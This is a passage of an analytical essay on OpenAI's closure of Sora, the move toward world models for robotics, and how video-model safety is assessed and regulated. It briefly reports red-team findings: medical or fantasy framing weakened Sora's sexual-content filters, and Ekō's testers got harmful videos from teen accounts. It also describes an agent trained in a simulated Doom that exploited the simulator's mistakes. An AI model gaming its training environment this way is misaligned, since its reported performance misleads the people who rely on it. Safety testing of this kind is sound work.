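Several headlines offered explanations that OpenAI had not given. Constantin's said that OpenAI killed Sora for the same reason Altman deleted TikTok: he couldn't stop scrolling. The summary below it said that Sora used too much computing power. Çelebi wrote that Altman had closed the app to avoid building the addictive features it needed to make money, but did not quote him saying so. The idea may have come from Altman's worries about incentives in that interview, which he raised while discussing the abandoned plan to put Sora into ChatGPT.

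Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* dismissed the talk of focus and said OpenAI had realised that Sora would never be profitable. This could well be true, but the Altman statement the article quotes is about where to put computing power, not profit. The Decoder called the lack of users "probably the deciding factor", reasoning that OpenAI would not have closed a fast-growing app. This seems the best guess. A shortage of chips explains why OpenAI had to cut something, and Sora was an obvious choice because its app had fallen from first to 126th place in the App Store.

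OpenAI did not give harm to the public as a reason for shutting down Sora. Gregory objects to this too, complaining in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) that "in the absence of real money, real investment, real will", things change only for business reasons.

### The move to robotics

The Decoder reported that the Sora researchers were told in an internal memo to work on systems that can "simulate arbitrary environments at high fidelity", with the eventual goal of "automating the physical economy". They do not appear to have published anything since. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Peebles announced on 17 April that he was leaving. The app went offline nine days later. Reece had guessed in March that the model might come back without the social app, and this may still happen through the talks with Peebles's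 film start-up. According to Huang's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up, but the two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that, according to the company, its researchers began the year assuming that the best route to robots was to build on models such as Sora, but its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had since proved able to control robots directly. OpenAI therefore moved the robotics researchers into its main research group, and says this will speed up the work.

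In an Nvidia study, an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8 per cent of attempts on a simulated test of handling objects, against 51.0 per cent for specialised robotics models. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, warns that simulation results often don't hold up in real deployments, and that a robot on a factory floor can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

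OpenAI has not said it is abandoning world simulation, and Google's work on testing robots inside a video model shows that the idea still has uses. But Altman bet that world models would be unusually important for AGI, and within about a year OpenAI had found what looks like a better approach for robots, the application it had singled out when it closed Sora. This weakens the case for releasing Sora to prepare people for simulated copies of themselves, but does not affect the case for releasing it to prepare them for deepfakes.

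### What the six months could have shown

OpenAI adapted to society by tightening its protections for actors, giving families a say over videos of dead relatives, and giving studios more control over their characters. These changes are the best evidence for early release, because real users exposed the problems and the company responded within weeks.

There is much less evidence that society adapted to Sora. OpenAI has published no measurement of whether users became better at judging video, and most of them left within a month, so they can't have had much practice. It is also hard to say what result Altman or Peebles would have accepted as a failure, since public alarm could count as the intended preview of what was coming and public calm as successful adaptation.

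OpenAI could have used the invitation system to test whether early access helps people tell real clips from fakes. It could have drawn some of the invitations by lottery. A month later, it could have shown the winners and the people still waiting a mix of real clips and fakes from another company's model, and asked them which were real. If the winners had correctly identified more of both, that would have supported the argument for early release. If they had caught more fakes but also rejected just as many more real clips, exposure would only have made them more suspicious. If the two groups had done equally well, the app would have taught the winners nothing that people outside it weren't already learning.

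The effect on institutions would have been harder to test, but OpenAI could have named some signs of it in advance. For example, it could have checked whether platforms showed the origin of Sora clips more often in March than in October, or whether newsrooms debunked fakes faster. If neither had changed, it would have been hard to argue that six months of exposure had usefully prepared society.

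## Which risks get assessed when a video model is called a simulator

Anyone assessing a video model's risks first has to decide what kind of thing it is. A tool for making clips can produce sexual images or fake news. A simulator can too, but its errors about the world can also injure people who rely on it. The name "world simulator" matters for safety only if a company's staff would have tested the same model for different risks had it been called a clip maker.

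### Whether a name can change a decision

The best-known evidence that wording can affect policy comes from a 2011 study by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. Participants read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Everyone saw the same statistics, but one version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. Asked what the city should do, 74 per cent of the "beast" readers proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56 per cent of the "virus" readers, who leaned more towards social reform. Only about 3 per cent of participants thought the metaphor had influenced them.

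Gerard Steen and colleagues disputed the finding in 2014. In four experiments, they added a version with no metaphor and had people rank the policies before and after reading. The metaphor made no difference, and people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinion on crime had shifted since their first study. They updated the list of policies and found the effect again. The effect may be real, but it is probably small, since it depends on which policies are listed.

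*AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI. He argues that an analogy matters in law because it suggests which existing rules fit a new technology, and that policymakers should compare several and notice what each leaves out.

We can't infer much from this about AI companies. The people in the crime experiments read one paragraph about an unfamiliar city and made one choice. A company's safety staff spend months with a model, know how it works, and answer to lawyers, so the word "simulator" should influence them less. But it could influence them more if it determines which specialists the company hires.

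"Simulator" can also be a literal description, unlike "virus" when applied to crime. Engineers who test robots in a video model are using it as a simulator, and anyone who learns of this use and adds robot accidents to the list of risks is reasoning correctly. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the name by giving two groups of risk assessors the same technical description under different names and comparing the risks they list. Without such an experiment, the best evidence is in the companies' safety documents, although these show only what the companies chose to publish.

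### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) introduces Sora as a foundation for models that can simulate the real world, but calls it a "video-generation tool" when assessing whether it poses a severe risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework then tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI thought only persuasion might be relevant, reasoning that the others involve computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, which are "beyond Sora's scope".

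The two descriptions are compatible, because an early model can be the foundation for something it isn't yet. The conclusion was also reasonable for Sora in December 2024. But the reasoning depends on what the model can do, so OpenAI should have revisited it for a successor with better physics. In its system card for Sora 2, OpenAI called the model a step towards more accurate simulation of the physical world but did not mention the Preparedness Framework. One likely reason is that OpenAI had revised the framework in April 2025 and stopped tracking persuasion, the only category it had considered relevant to Sora.

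Both cards are mainly about what the videos show. For the first Sora, outside testers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generations. They found that medical or fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more. They also uploaded the most worrying clip they could get as the starting point for something worse.

OpenAI put safeguards at three levels:

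- **Prompt:** Classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories, checked text and images before either model generated anything. For the first Sora, OpenAI also kept lists of blocked words and had a language model rewrite prompts to remove public figures' names.
- **Output:** Classifiers checked the finished video. For the first Sora they sampled two frames a second for child safety and one a second for deceptive election content, so they could miss something that appeared very briefly. For Sora 2, OpenAI added checks on transcripts of the sound, and a model trained to reason about its content policies.
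- **Account:** The first Sora was for adults only. Sora 2 admitted teenagers, with stricter filters for anyone who seemed to be under 18. In both cases users could report videos, and OpenAI could remove them and penalise the people who made them.

The figures for the first Sora come from fairly small tests. Its filters stopped 97.6 per cent of about 200 attempts at nudity or suggestive content, so about five got through. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1 to 6 per cent. The filter for deceptive election content caught 98 per cent of violations, but about 11 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. Another classifier recognised 1,555 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children. It also flagged 323 of 1,050 pictures of fictional children, which OpenAI's rules allowed if they weren't sexual.

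For Sora 2, OpenAI ran hostile prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, then measured how well the filters sorted the resulting videos.

| Category | Unsafe content blocked (%) | Harmless content allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4 | 97.6 |
| Self-harm | 99.7 | 94.6 |
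| Violence and gore | 95.1 | 97.0 |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8 | 99.1 |

The self-harm filter was the strictest and blocked more harmless material than any other. OpenAI gave no figure for fraud or for non-sexual misuse of a likeness, such as the clip in which Maya accepts a job in Lisbon.

*OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, by the campaign group Ekō, reports that the group's researchers opened teen accounts and quickly generated videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm. This doesn't refute OpenAI's figure of 99.7 per cent, because a determined tester can usually find the exceptions. But OpenAI's figures are for the filters applied to all users, and it published no separate result for the stricter teenage settings.

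### What Google, Runway and ByteDance published

Google presents Genie 4 as a simulator much more directly. Google DeepMind writes on the model's page that training and testing AI agents in more lifelike environments brings their use in the physical world closer. In the page's two-paragraph section on responsibility, it writes that Google evaluated whether Genie 4 would generate harmful or malicious content, gave the model to trusted testers first, and puts a hidden watermark on everything it generates. The section doesn't include any results from the evaluation. When Google announced Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that the model's open-ended, real-time generation created new safety challenges, but they didn't name any.

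Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, with entries up to 5 November 2026, lists cards for Google's language, video and robotics models but none for Genie, although subscribers had been using Genie 3 since January. Genie 4 opened to subscribers later in November, so a card may still follow. Fortune (2025) reports that Google committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The Genie 4 page covers all of these except inappropriate uses.

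Genie 4 draws on Gemini Omni, a family of video models, one of which does have a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the model as able to simulate real-world physics and suggests that generated video can speed up robotics. Its safety section covers deliberate misuse and failures during innocent use. Those failures could in principle include a wrong prediction that damages a robot, but the measures Google describes are about content. Google also restricted a feature that changes what people in a video say. The card links to a report on severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro but includes no such results for Omni Flash.

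Runway sells GWM-1 partly as a safety measure. In its product announcement, it recommends testing robot policies inside the model because this is "significantly safer than real-world testing". The test itself is safer because a simulated robot can't hit anyone. But the robot's safety in later real-world use depends on how often simulated and real trials agree, and Runway's description of the robotics model gives no figure for that. Runway also offers generated characters for tutoring and customer service, and promises they can sustain long conversations.

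ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has described its Seedance models in two ways. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), a technical report from April, presented the series as an effort to reconstruct the complexity of the real world. In July, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced Seedance 2.5 as a video creation model for demanding fields such as film and advertising. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists Seedance 2.0's architecture, size and training data as undisclosed.

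The safeguards reported for Seedance have more to do with complaints than with how the model is described. In February 2026, ByteDance suspended a feature that generated a personal voice from a photograph of a face (Wu, 2026, *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices*). In March, after a controversy over deepfakes and a complaint from the Motion Picture Association, it blocked uploads showing real faces and the unauthorised generation of copyrighted characters. It also added visible watermarks and C2PA records, The Next Web (2026) reported. The OECD's entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026), lists copyright and likeness as the concerns. ByteDance added more safeguards in August, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute*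 (2026).

### Two checklists

A video model sold as a media tool should be assessed for risks involving likeness, deception, sexual content, minors and copyright. If people use it as a simulator, the assessment should also cover misplaced trust in its predictions, failures that carry over into robots or vehicles, long immersive sessions, and agents that train or act inside it. In the table, "tested" means the company published a figure, and "safeguard" means it described a measure but published no figure for it.

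| Checklist | Risk | Sora card | Sora 2 card | Genie 4 page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media tool | Likeness | Safeguard | Tested for sexual content | General content check |
| Media tool | Deception | Tested for elections | Tested for political persuasion | Watermark |
| Media tool | Sexual content | Tested | Tested | General content check |
| Media tool | Minors | Tested | Safeguard | General content check |
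| Media tool | Copyright | Safeguard | Absent | Absent |
| Simulator | Trust in predictions | Absent | Absent | Limitations listed |
| Simulator | Robots and vehicles | Absent | Absent | Robotics use promoted |
| Simulator | Long sessions | Absent | Absent | Limit of about a minute |
| Simulator | Agents inside the model | Absent | Absent | Agent training promoted |

A risk left out of an assessment may still have protections. OpenAI left copyright out of the Sora 2 system card, but its safety page for the app described blocks on music that imitated living artists and a way for creators to request removals. OpenAI also limited teenagers' scrolling, although SecurityBrief UK noted that the company did not say what the limits were, so outsiders could not judge whether they were strict enough.

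A model's name does not seem to decide which risks a company assesses. If it did, Google should have published the most about simulation failures. Google lists limitations of Genie 4, such as drifting objects and imperfect copies of real places, but it presents these as limits on the product's quality, and its safety measures are much like those for a model that makes advertisements. The companies probably check content because they already have filters for it, and because actors, film studios and regulators complain when the filters fail, whereas nobody has yet complained publicly about an injury caused by a generated simulation.

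### How the law classifies these systems

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates video models by what they produce and what people use them for. Since 2 August 2026, companies whose systems generate video have had to mark it in a form that software can detect, although systems already on the market got a few months longer. People who publish a deepfake have to disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obvious art or satire. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes places and events as well as people, so a realistic generated street in Lisbon could count even if nobody is in it.

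A ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and a company could not escape it by calling its product a simulator. It is part of an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

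The Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, a category that probably includes many large video models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Its developer must then document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines treat models built only to simulate weather or physical systems as too narrow to qualify. Calling Genie 4 a simulator wouldn't put it in that group, because it generates video from text.

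The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has to assess dangers such as loss of control. That assessment could cover agents trained inside a video model. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train Sora 2, so outsiders can't tell whether the model crossed this threshold.

Robots and vehicles come under other rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include testing and accuracy, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Vehicles mostly fall under separate legislation. EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, already require manufacturers to show that any simulations they offer as evidence are credible. The video companies' documents lack this kind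 of check, which applies to manufacturers because they use the simulations as evidence.

American law concentrates on people's likenesses. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since 19 May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in 2025, proposed a broader national right over digital copies of a person's voice and appearance. Some states have gone further. Tennessee has protected voices against AI imitation since 2024. From 2 August 2026, California's labelling law requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in generated video and offer a free tool for detecting them.

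China's rules come closest to regulating simulators by name. The "deep synthesis" rules that took effect in January 2023 cover digital simulation that generates virtual scenes. They also cover face and voice editing, which requires the consent of the person shown. Under labelling rules in force since 1 September 2025, a generated virtual scene needs a visible notice on its opening screen. In December 2025, China's internet regulator also proposed that humanlike companion services should remind users to take a break after two hours. This is one of the few government attempts to address long sessions, and it might apply to a generated world full of talking characters. But the rules for virtual scenes are still about labelling, which doesn't help a robot that trains in a generated scene.

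### Are content rules enough?

The argument for keeping to content rules is that the known victims of video models were harmed by what the videos showed. Justine Ezarik objected to sexualised clips, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s family objected to degrading ones. Filtering out a simulator's bad predictions would not have helped them. Sora 2's filters still missed about one in 20 of the violent test videos, so a safety team with limited time has filters to improve before it turns to hypothetical accidents.

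Responsibility can also reasonably fall on whoever uses the simulation. Google can't know whether a developer will use Genie 4 to design a game or train a forklift, and the forklift's manufacturer already has to make a safe machine. People are unlikely to become absorbed for long in generated worlds that last a minute. On this view, governments should wait until simulators cause problems that product-safety law can't handle.

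The main weakness of content rules is that a simulation can be inaccurate without showing anything objectionable. In an invented example, a kitchen robot drops a hot pan in 2 per cent of real attempts, but the video model shows a drop in only 0.5 per cent. The manufacturer allows up to 1 per cent, so it approves the robot based on the simulation. In 10,000 real attempts, the robot drops about 200 pans instead of the expected 50. A content filter would not have caught the error, because every generated clip was harmless.

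Training makes the problem worse, because a program trained inside a model is rewarded for exploiting the model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in 2018 with their simulation of *Doom*, where the player must survive monsters' fireballs. Their program learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In the version with the least random predictions, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the simulation but only 193 in the actual game, slightly worse than a player moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the predictions more random. With the best setting, the program survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the game.

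The worst their program could do was lose a video game, but companies now have more serious uses in mind. Zidan and colleagues list compounding errors and the transfer from simulation to reality among the field's persistent problems. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3 that generates events its cars hardly ever meet. Simulation is most useful for these events, but they also have the least real footage to check it against. In heise's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Parker-Holder sees the greatest potential of world models in teaching robots to understand human behaviour in unpredictable situations, but simulated human behaviour is harder to verify than a simulated falling ball.

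Access is widening too, now that outside developers can build on Genie 4. A start-up may turn to a world model because it can't afford the thousands of real trials that a large robotics company can run to check a simulation.

Content rules were the right priority for a consumer app like Sora, though its filters and permissions had gaps. Content rules are not enough for a model whose developer recommends it for testing robots or training agents. That recommendation is a better trigger for extra checks than the name "simulator", because a company can change the name without changing the product. Aviation authorities similarly check how closely a flight simulator matches the aircraft before pilots can count training in it.

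Google's robotics researchers have already checked a Veo-based simulator against real trials, but they published the results as robotics research. A model card for Genie 4 could include the same kind of comparison for each use Google recommends, with separate error rates for familiar and unfamiliar situations. A robot manufacturer could then see how many real trials it still needs.
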